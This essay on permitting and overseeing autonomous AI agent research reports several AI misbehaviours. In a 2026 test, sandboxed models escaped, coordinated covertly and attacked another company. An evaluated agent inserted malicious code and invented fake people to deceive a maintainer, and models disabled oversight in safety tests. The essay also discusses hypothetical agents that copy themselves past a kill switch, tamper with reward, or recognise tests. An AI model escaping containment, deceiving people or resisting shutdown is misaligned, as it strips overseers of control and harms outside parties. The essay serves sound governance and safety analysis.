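# Whether and How Research on Autonomous AI Agents Should Be Permitted and Overseen

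## What counts as an experiment with an autonomous agent, and what is disputed

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each action. Companies and academics run experiments to learn how these agents behave, and people disagree about whether such experiments should need permission first. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that it had tested how well its models could break into computer systems without the filters that normally keep them from high-risk hacking. Fortune (2026) reported the test after the models had got into another company's systems. The case raises the question of who had to approve the test before it began.

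As far as OpenAI's own documents show, only people at OpenAI decide which safeguards its models need. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Those steps mainly concern deployment, meaning putting a model to use. For a model still in development, the framework requires safeguards only once the model reaches a threshold called Critical. One of the models in the July test was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so rules written around deployment seem to have barely applied to it.

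### What an agent is

There is no settled definition of an autonomous agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, applies four tests rather than choosing a definition. The system must make consequential decisions without constant input from its user. It must pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, which in practice means making at least three tool calls on its own. It must be able to change things on a computer and choose which tools to use. Finally, it must cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent much more broadly, as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

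A licence for "agents" would cover a great deal of harmless software under one of these definitions but not under the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs all day in the background of an application and can only do sums with a calculator. Anthropic's wording arguably covers this agent. But the agent would fail at least two of the four tests in the index, because it cannot change anything on the computer and handles only one kind of task.

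Feng and colleagues use the calculator example to separate two properties that are often confused. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent has. Autonomy is the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The calculator agent has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while an agent with dozens of tools that asks its user before each step has a lot of agency and little autonomy. They therefore argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can take one model with one set of tools and build it to ask its user constantly or never.

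### One task at five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user. They compare the levels by keeping the task and the agent's abilities the same. In their example, a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent works on the user's own computer and can click through programs, browse the web, run code and write documents.

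At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports and completes lines of code. The agent takes only actions that the user has asked for or approved.

A level 2 user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might read and summarise reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. If the agent encounters a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The user can take over the agent's share of the work at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.

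At level 3, the agent leads and the user acts as a consultant. The agent plans the literature review, asks the user which areas deserve a closer look, and checks its references with the user. The user can comment, pause the work and ask the agent to redo steps, but may be unable to take over or edit what the agent has written.

At level 4, where the user is an approver, the user and the agent barely communicate. The user lists in advance the actions that need consent, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments and chooses its own datasets. It requests a password at a login screen and skips any other article it cannot open. Near the end, it proposes a format for the report and waits for the user to approve or reject it.

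In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the level 5 user is an observer who sends a request and receives a finished report with code and figures. While the agent works, the user can read a log of its activity but can't give input, and the only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off. When a level 5 agent runs into an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions until one works or changes course to avoid it. In a literature review, that mostly means finding another article, but in a hacking test the obstacle can be the boundary of the test environment, which the agent may then try to get past.

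Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of building such an agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a possible case for one when the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world. The case for the most autonomous experiments therefore depends heavily on the environment staying closed.

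The scale describes well what a developer has left for the user to do, but it is a weaker guide to danger, for a reason its inventors give. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money alone, while a level 4 agent fails unless its user clicks "approve" once. A safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the level 4 agent as safer, although one click removes the difference. An agent's level also doesn't show whether the emergency switch works.

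Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies check an agent's autonomy level. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will behave at a given level and no higher. A government institute, a nonprofit or a private firm would run its own tests and issue a certificate, which would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or surroundings. To find the level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then add increasing help from a user until it passed. This procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from ability, because an agent built to run alone but bad at the task would need help to pass and so be assigned a low level.

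Other measurements cover how agents are used instead of how they are designed. Anthropic records how long its coding agent works before it stops, how often users let it proceed without approving each action, and how often they interrupt it. People easily confuse these measurements with a better-known figure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete half the time, using estimates of how long they would take a human. A figure of five hours means that the tasks would take a human about five hours. The agent may finish much sooner, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone was watching.

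### Four settings for an experiment

In this dispute, an experiment is any training run, evaluation or trial in which people let an agent act so they can learn what it does, unlike a product that a company offers to customers. Experiments take place in four settings, which differ a good deal in who might be affected and who finds out.

The least obvious of them is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Many of those tasks now involve real software tools, so the model is already acting as an agent before its training is finished. OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every training workload that used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company has since moved towards treating training as a step that needs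 its own justification. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

In an internal evaluation, staff give a model a task to find out what it can do or is inclined to do. The July hacking test was an evaluation of this kind. OpenAI deliberately left the filters off because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability, and refusals would have hidden some of it. Companies learn the most about dangerous abilities from the experiments with the fewest safeguards inside the model, so safety in those experiments depends more heavily on the environment around the model.

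A company's own staff may also use the agents it builds. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that the system does useful work but only inside the organisation that built it. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which developers have built to comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer would get, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Much of this is ordinary work, and it becomes an experiment to the extent that the company is also studying the agent's behaviour. The line is blurry because an agent that can launch a training run can start a new experiment, and it may then be hard to name the person who agreed to it.

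The remaining setting is the open internet, where researchers give an agent a browser, perhaps an email account and some money, and let it deal with people and websites that have no part in the study. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research inside sandboxes, internal deployment under close monitoring, and external deployment. It has no separate category for trials on the open internet, which are done for research but expose the agent to the outside world as an external deployment does.

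The public normally learns about AI systems once they are on sale, when users complain, journalists write and outside researchers run their own tests. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals. News of training runs, evaluations and staff use comes out when the company chooses to release it. Companies publish test results alongside new models, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether systems that stay inside a company go through the same assessment. Even for products, Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the 240 pieces of safety-related information they looked for about their 30 agents.

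Outsiders can discover trials on the open internet by chance, when they encounter the agent. They may not realize that it is an AI, because most of the products in the index do not disclose this by default.

Outside researchers have begun to get limited inside access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

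### Three questions that get mixed up

People debating this research tend to conflate whether the experiment should be allowed, whether people can stop the agent once it is running, and whether anyone can prevent uncontrolled agents from arising.

Permission to run an experiment can come from a company, an ethics board or a state. Licensing is the strict form, which forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it in advance. A ban goes further because no authority can approve the activity.

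Controllability is the ability of identifiable people to limit, correct and halt an agent in operation. It depends mainly on two techniques, containment and monitoring. Containment uses technical isolation to keep an agent's actions inside a test environment, usually a sandbox, which is a computer environment cut off from other systems. The environment for the July test was supposed to have a single opening, an internal service through which the models could install software packages. Monitoring means recording and reviewing an agent's actions or written reasoning, so that people or other models can notice harmful conduct and stop it. Some monitoring systems have what SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls "circuit breakers", which call in a human once the agent crosses a set threshold.

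Approving an experiment does not make the agent controllable. Imagine that a university ethics board approves a two-week trial in which a level 5 agent runs a small online shop from a rented server, with a working emergency switch. On the fourth day the agent, whose goal is to keep the shop online, rents a second server and starts a copy of itself there. The researchers press the switch, which stops the original, but the copy keeps running the shop. A sensible board would have demanded evidence beforehand that the switch would stop every copy. But its approval would then be only as reliable as that evidence, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone can produce it.

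A ban on experiments may not prevent emergence, meaning the appearance of agents that nobody controls, whether or not anyone meant to make them. Suppose a state bans all research on autonomous agents and every laboratory obeys. A shopkeeper buys an ordinary agent product, gives it a payment account, tells it to cover its own server costs and keep trading, and then dies. Nobody has broken the ban, because nobody was trying to learn anything and so there was no experiment. If the agent can also move or copy itself, it is close to what some writers call a self-sovereign agent. If the shop is a company with no human left in charge, the result is close to an algorithmic entity. A ban that also covered products might have prevented this, but it would restrict far more than research.

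Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues at SIPRI use "emergence" differently, to mean behaviour that a group shows but its individual members do not, as in an ant colony. They worry that agents from different companies, each acceptable alone, might learn from interacting with one another to get around their developers' safeguards. This too could happen among products on general sale. Stopping the agents would also be harder, because each company can shut off only its own.

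## The arguments for banning, licensing or freely permitting the research

### The case against building fully autonomous agents

The main academic case for prohibition is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that developers should never build agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during the July 2026 hacking test.

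Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much of a program the model controls, whereas Feng and colleagues rank them by the role left to the user. Mitchell's scale has five levels. At the first, the program prints the model's answer. At the second, the model picks between paths that a developer has written, and at the third, it picks a tool and fills in the inputs. At the fourth, a "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and when to stop, but it can use only the functions people have given it. At the fifth, the model writes new code and the program runs it, and Mitchell and colleagues list the system alone as being in control.

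One argument against developing fully autonomous agents is that risks to people grow as users hand over control. Proponents add that an agent free to write and run any code has the means to override human control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this risk. They conclude that developers should stop below the top level of autonomy.

To support the premise about risk, they collected statements about agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news stories. They sorted these under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how increasing autonomy would affect each. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so the premise is a reasoned judgement. It is most convincing on security, where they give a specific reason for drawing the line at agents that write their own code. At the lower four levels, developers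 control the code an agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders, for example, but an agent that writes its own code can create breaches that no developer foresaw.

They would still allow "semi-autonomous" agents, over which people keep some control. They want more research on override systems and on ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, Mitchell said innovation is most needed in guardrails, security and privacy.

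"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" does not make clear which agents it would ban. Its sample code for the highest level of autonomy has two commands, one that creates code from a user's request and one that runs it. Ordinary coding assistants already do this. But the paper's text also requires the agent to go beyond "predefined constraints", which a coding assistant inside a sandbox arguably does not do. A ban based on the sample code would cover tools that programmers use every day, while one based on the text would depend on who had set the constraints and whether the agent stayed within them.

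*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently, as an AI system developing its own objectives without "responsible human oversight". The paper uses a three-level scale from 1990, in which a system first achieves the objectives it is given, then adapts to changes around it, and finally develops its own objectives. A coding agent that keeps to its user's goal would not be fully autonomous under this definition, however much code it wrote.

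The paper gives 12 arguments, from human extinction to job losses. The most relevant one cites safety tests in which models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Several others, including those about bias and jobs, apply just as well to systems that people supervise closely. The paper also cites an OECD count of AI incidents in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years, then began climbing in February 2023 and passed 600. The count is poor evidence about autonomy in particular, because ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it.

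Adewumi and colleagues reject any expiry date for their position, because they think some of their arguments will hold however good the technology gets. Their practical demand is milder than this suggests, because they define full autonomy partly by the lack of responsible oversight and leave developers and other stakeholders to decide what responsible oversight means in each case. A company could therefore meet the demand with arrangements it designed itself.

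### From rising risk to a ban

The risk of a car journey rises with speed, which is a reason for a speed limit but not for a ban on driving. Similarly, the fact that risk rises with autonomy doesn't by itself show that developers should avoid a particular level of autonomy. One would also have to show that the extra benefits are too small to justify the risk, and that no safeguard short of not building the agent would be enough.

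Mitchell and colleagues find that agents can become more helpful, more efficient and more relevant to a user's needs as autonomy increases, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise describes autonomy as amplifying both good and bad effects. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit. That is plausible only if semi-autonomous agents can deliver nearly all of the gains, and Mitchell and colleagues don't show that they can.

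They barely distinguish developing an agent from releasing it when they discuss safeguards. They warn, for example, that an agent could drain a bank account or impersonate its user on social media, but it could do either only if someone had connected it to real accounts. An agent that writes its own code inside a sealed sandbox can do little harm unless it gets out. Their argument therefore supports a ban on release better than a ban on experiments, although the July test shows that a sandbox can fail.

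Another objection is that semi-autonomous systems also fail, because the people supervising them stop checking. Mitchell and colleagues end with a case where checking worked. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the false alarm by comparing different warning systems. But those people could consult independent evidence and had strong reasons to be careful, while someone approving an agent's hundredth action of the afternoon may have neither.

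Both papers recognise that people can trust AI too much. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time. Adewumi and colleagues cite research linking reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking among students. They treat "blind trust" as a reason to require human oversight, but the overseer can also trust the system blindly.

Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful and a careful reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones, so one action in 10,000 does harm. If the developer improves the agent until only one action in 5,000 is harmful, but the reviewer relaxes and catches just 20% of those, one action in 6,250 does harm, which is a higher rate than before the improvement.

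This means that calling an agent "semi-autonomous" doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Full autonomy is no safer, since one action in 5,000 would do harm without any reviewer. The danger is greatest if a company gives an agent wider access because a person is nominally watching it. An agent with access to customers' accounts and an inattentive supervisor could easily do more damage than an unsupervised one in a sandbox.

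### The case for leaving research free

The defenders of full autonomy whom the two papers cite mostly defend the finished system rather than the freedom to experiment. Mitchell and colleagues mention Lambrinos and Scheier, who argued in 1996 that building complete autonomous agents helps people understand human intelligence. They also mention Alex Garland, director of *Ex Machina*, for the idea that strong AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality. Adewumi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who advocated fully autonomous AI in 2023 but acknowledged that it might be unsafe as it adapts. They also cite Riesen, who made a moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war.

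The political case for freedom is broader. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) summarises it as a warning that premature rules would sacrifice gains in drug discovery and in access to medical and legal expertise, and would let China get ahead. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that China is the reason President Trump has opposed a slowdown.

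Supporters of free research can also argue that nobody can measure or reduce the dangers of an agent without building one. OpenAI removed its filters for the July test to measure what its models could do. Even the methods Mitchell and colleagues propose for verifying that agents stay within limits would have to be tested on agents.

The best reply is that the tests themselves can do harm. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) recounts a security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests for such dangers. The agent being evaluated tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake people to persuade a real maintainer to accept it. Michael Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that some advanced agents cannot be tested in a way that is both safe and informative. A defender of testing can answer that the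 institute learned something valuable and can now improve its containment. That seems to me a good reason to allow testing under conditions, but not to let anyone run tests without approval.

Another argument against a ban is that it would move the work to people who take less care. This depends on how easily others could do the work. Training the most powerful models takes specialised computing hardware, and the AI Policy Institute describes proposals to control access to it through licences and checks on the hardware itself. Such controls would make it harder for the work to move. But someone who already has a capable model can turn it into what Mitchell and colleagues call a fully autonomous agent with little more than the two commands they give. That person could easily evade a ban on doing so without leaving the country. The argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on autonomous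 agents, as Mitchell and colleagues define them, than against limits on training the most powerful models.

The argument that a ban would drive research abroad is weaker than it seems, because any burdensome safety rule gives researchers some reason to move. If that were enough to reject a ban, it would also be enough to reject licensing and most other regulation. A government also cannot assume that research done at home is careful, since the incidents of 2026 involved a leading American company and a British government institute.

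Finally, a ban would mean giving up benefits. Mitchell and colleagues cite claims that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. They reply that people should keep some control over such systems if anyone builds them. On this view, a ban on full autonomy would give up only the benefits that a partly supervised system couldn't provide.

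That difference may be small for booking travel and large for research that a person cannot keep up with. Adewumi and colleagues consider the claim that human involvement is a bottleneck, and respond that removing people would make them redundant and cause them to lose their sense of value. This is a serious concern, but it doesn't refute the claim that the work would go faster. A temporary halt would only delay the benefits, but if agents really do speed up drug discovery, the delay would harm patients.

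### Permission for irreversible acts

The effects of licensing depend heavily on what the licence covers. An authority could license a type of agent or a particular study. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) instead proposes requiring permission for irreversible acts. It draws an analogy with medicine, where nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug must have a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration. Salfeld-Nebgen concludes that an agent may plan without restriction, as long as it cannot carry out a high-risk act until independent sources have confirmed that the conditions are met.

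Suppose an agent has written a new feature and wants to add it to a company's live software. The agent can't do this itself, so it tells a central hub what it intends to do. The hub issues a random identifier for the request and a list of the evidence the hub requires. The agent then contacts three independent services, which run the automated tests, record the code reviews and scan for security flaws. Each service returns a digitally signed statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time. The agent can't forge these statements because it doesn't have the services' signing keys.

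The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, makes sure nothing is missing, and applies a fixed rule. The code must pass tests that cover at least 80% of it, at least two reviewers must have approved it with no comments left unresolved, and the security scan must show no critical or high-severity flaws. The hub would reject last week's clean scan because it carries the identifier of a different request. If everything is in order, the hub installs the code or gives the agent narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log in which any change to an old entry invalidates the later ones.

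This approach doesn't require anyone to define an autonomous agent, so harmless software such as the calculator agent is exempt unless it attempts a listed act. The automatic checks also don't become less careful with repetition, as human reviewers can. But the analogy with medicine is incomplete. An authority must register doctors before they can prescribe anything, so medical regulation controls who may act as well as which acts they may perform.

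Salfeld-Nebgen admits that the rule covers only acts that an organisation has listed as high-risk, and that an agent could split a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps. A signature also proves only that a service made a statement, which may be false or misleading. The British incident shows how this could matter. If an agent used fake identities to win over two reviewers, the review service would accurately report two approvals and the hub would count them.

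The most serious gap appears when an agent acts outside the channels it was given. According to Techdirt's account of the METR investigation, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate in the July test found a way to communicate. They left more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week on the main message board METR studied, which was part of a software package repository. About 700 of the agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could have listed "contact another company's server" as an act requiring permission, but an agent that had found another route to the server could contact it without going through the hub. Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme works only if the hub is the sole route to the act, so it depends on containment.

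It is also slow, and Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that collecting several statements for each act may be too burdensome for routine, high-volume work. A training run in which many agents act continuously is probably that kind of work, so people would have to choose in advance a few acts that require statements and rely on other safeguards for the rest.

### Control instead of permission

One could argue from these failures that rules should focus less on who may run an experiment and more on requiring control over agents, since a permit doesn't give anyone the power to stop one. Unlike a ban on research, such a requirement could also cover commercial products.

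Anyone who demands control must say how much evidence of it is enough. For example, a developer could satisfy a vague demand for "an off switch" with any of three measures that the AI Policy Institute distinguishes: cutting off access to the hardware that AI systems run on, revoking access to a deployed model, or shutting down a data centre's power or network. The developer could do so even if an agent had already copied itself to a computer elsewhere.

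Even a precise demand leaves open how reliable a shutdown switch must be. If testers press the switch 300 times and it works every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of cases. This limit comes from a rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials. A 1% failure rate among 1,200 agents, the number that METR found communicating in the July test, would leave about 12 running. With 3,000 successful trials, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or roughly one agent. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that agents behave the same way in real use as in tests, but an agent that recognises a test could behave differently.

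Whether one surviving agent is acceptable depends on what that agent could do, and can't be determined from the statistics. A technical standard still requires permission, because someone has to choose it and decide when a developer has met it. If the company decides, it is giving itself permission, much as OpenAI's leadership does now. If a state decides and the experiment must wait for its decision, the standard works as a licence with a technical exam.

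Controllability still matters because it changes what the authority should examine. An ethics board might ask about a researcher's purpose and qualifications, but under this approach the authority asks whether named people can stop the particular agent in its particular environment. The authority can also withdraw its approval during an experiment if new evidence shows that they can't.

Much of the evidence about control comes from running agents, so a regulator that demanded full proof of control before any experiment would block the research needed to produce it. The obvious solution is to proceed in stages, starting with weaker agents in tighter containment and allowing more only as evidence accumulates. I think this is the most defensible form of the position, but it requires judging at every stage whether success with a weaker agent is good evidence about a stronger one.

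### What the polls asked

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about developing or releasing powerful AI rather than about experiments with agents. The closest question is in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey described "expert-level AI" to respondents as autonomous systems that can independently pursue complex goals. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* gives the main results.

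Support for a halt varies widely with the alternatives a poll offers. The table compares that survey with the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams.

| Poll | Date and sample | Choice or proposal | Support for a halt or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters from online panels | Temporary ban on building more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
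| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | How companies should develop expert-level AI | 57% (17% never; 40% not until proven controllable and safe) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; another 47% slow down |
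| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026; more than 1,300 likely voters | Proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds |

The ban option in the AI Policy Institute's survey would make more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe. The guardrails option included measures that would prevent AI from evading human control. Respondents were therefore comparing a ban with guardrails that work, and whether such guardrails exist is one of the main points in dispute. The result shows that most people would prefer guardrails to a ban if the guardrails worked.

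Support for control itself is very high. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These were agree-or-disagree statements with no opposing argument, which tends to inflate agreement. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), an online poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19–20 February, had respondents choose between human control with a dependable off switch and more AI independence for the sake of speed and scale. They chose control by 77% to 11%.

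That poll also asked whether developers should avoid designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. About 76% agreed, but the question combined four abilities. Someone worried only about the weapons might have agreed, so the figure is weak evidence that people oppose agents that copy themselves.

People agree less about who should decide. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey found that international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the most popular choices, with AI companies fourth. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Fox News (2026) found that 1,002 registered voters, polled on 15–18 May, split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate its rules with other countries.

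The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking about licensing when it compared AI oversight to the way regulators review new drugs. Voters preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. But the review would take place before a company widely released a model, and OpenAI never intended to release one of the models in the July test. The survey didn't ask the 40% who want expert-level AI halted until somebody proves it controllable whether they support the experiments needed to produce that proof or want those halted as well.

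## Theoretical results on whether control can be guaranteed in advance

Requiring proof that an AI system is controllable makes sense only if such a proof could exist. Mathematics limits what anyone can prove in advance, but these limits are narrower than they first appear.

### Why no test works for every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no procedure can always tell whether a superintelligent program will harm people. Their argument, published in a journal in 2021, relies on a 1930s result about the halting problem.

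The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, with a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Watching the program run gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year might still stop later. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure gives the right answer for every program and input.

To see why, suppose someone has written a perfect halting test. A programmer could then build a contrary program that takes any program's code and uses the test to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If the result is "stops", the contrary program runs forever, and if the result is "runs forever", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever the test predicts, so the test cannot be perfect.

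Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm by attaching a harmful command to the end of an arbitrary program. The combined program runs the arbitrary part in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then carries out the command, so it does harm if and only if the arbitrary part stops. A perfect test for harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test can exist.

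For example, the arbitrary part might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop when it finds one. To classify the combined program, the test would have to determine whether such a number exists, which is a question about arithmetic rather than AI.

Extending the argument to superintelligence requires the further assumption that the system can run any program and perform at least one harmful act. Under this assumption, no test can judge the system correctly on every input. Agents that write and run their own code already come close to meeting the assumption, so the result isn't limited to superintelligence.

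The paper's title is misleading, however, because the proof is not about sandboxes. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise allows it to act. A strategy that blocked everything would be perfectly safe but would not meet this definition. Regulators don't need a perfect test because they can tolerate false alarms. They could refuse every program submitted without a proof of safety, since a computer can check a proof even though no computer can find one for every safe program.

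The theorem also permits proofs about restricted designs. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is pessimistic about confining powerful AI but acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends building AI models that always halt. If the arbitrary part of the combined program may take at most a million steps, a tester can run it in isolation for that many steps and see whether it finishes, so the halting problem is no longer an obstacle. A computer could then in principle determine whether the design is safe, though the step limit does not itself make it safe.

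Alfonseca and colleagues reply that proofs of this kind work only for very limited software, such as train scheduling systems. They argue that a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input. This is a good practical argument that useful agents will be hard to verify, but it is not a theorem.

It also overlooks the possibility of verifying the barrier instead of the agent. If the only connection between a sandbox and the internet is a small program that discards every message, an engineer who knows nothing about the agent might still be able to prove that the program discards everything the agent sends. The proof would cover only that connection, so it would not help if someone had left another one open or if the agent persuaded a member of staff to carry a file out. For the sandbox in OpenAI's July 2026 test,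 a proof would have had to cover everything that could pass through the software installation service.

The result therefore means that no law can rely on one official test to classify every possible agent correctly. A law could still require developers to prove something about their own design, and the result gives no special reason to ban agents. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle this.

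### Why a planner might secure its own reward

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue directly for a ban on long-term planning agents. These are algorithms designed to choose whichever plan they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. The central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

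*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) provides the formal groundwork, beginning with a thought experiment. In it, a box has a screen that displays a number between 0 and 1, and this number accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the screen, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. Reward might depend on the number on the screen, in which case the agent has to improve the world, or on the number that reaches the camera, in which case the agent could hold up a card with a 1 on it. An agent that is uncertain between the two has a reason to try the card, which will work because the computer passes on whatever the camera films.

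People could still take the card away. Once the agent has maximum reward, it can improve its prospects only by making interruption less likely, and it can always reduce that risk a little further by using more energy and equipment. Cohen argues that people would end up competing with the agent for the energy they need to grow food.

This conclusion requires several assumptions. The agent must form and test hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and must gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not start out so sure that reward comes from the intended task that it never considers tampering. Experimenting with the signal must lose the agent little compared with the reward at stake. Taking control must be possible, and the agent must be able to outmanoeuvre the people trying to prevent it.

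In a made-up example, an agent gains by taking control of its reward signal only if it has both a long time horizon and a good chance of success. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 units of reward a day by doing its job and would earn 1 unit a day if it controlled the signal. An attempt to take control forfeits ten days of reward, and if it fails, people switch the agent off for good. Over 1,000 days, the job brings in 800 units. An attempt with a 95% chance of success brings in about 940 on average, but one with a 50% chance brings in only 495. Over 20 days, the job brings in 16 units, while even the 95% attempt brings in an average of 9.5.

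### Why testing may not help

To test whether an agent would escape human control, a tester could give it a real opportunity to do so. If the agent succeeds, the test has caused the loss of control it was meant to prevent. The tester could use a fake opportunity instead, but a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well to pass it. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that fake opportunities might work for years, and support hundreds of papers, until an agent recognised one as fake.

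This is a serious problem for any plan to start with weaker agents and proceed in stages. In the example above, an agent with a 50% chance of taking control successfully does its job just as faithfully as an agent that would never try. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about a later version with a 95% chance. Bad behaviour is still informative, and an agent that overestimated its chances might try too early and give people a warning, but developers can't rely on this happening.

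Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The ban would apply even to a research prototype that was never deployed. In the interview, Cohen proposed writing the definition into law, listing capabilities that suggest an agent could escape control, and estimating the computation needed to train such an agent. Systems trained with less computation would be exempt, as would those that purely imitate people.

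Cohen admits that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even wonderful. The proposal covers them because nobody yet knows how to tell them apart from dangerous ones, and Cohen would relax the ban if researchers found a way. A weakness is that regulators would have to set the threshold without being able to test the agents just above it. They could set it low to be safe, but that would prohibit more of the useful research.

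A narrower rule could limit how far ahead agents plan. Cohen describes a design in which an agent and a human operator share a sealed room, and the agent's goal covers only the reward it receives before the door opens. The operator can leave with useful advice, but the agent gains nothing from influencing events outside. The period has to end reliably, because a one-hour limit might not hold if the agent could break the clock after an hour and a half. In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) acknowledges that such designs appear to make systems less capable, and infers that countries will have to coordinate to prevent a race towards riskier ones.

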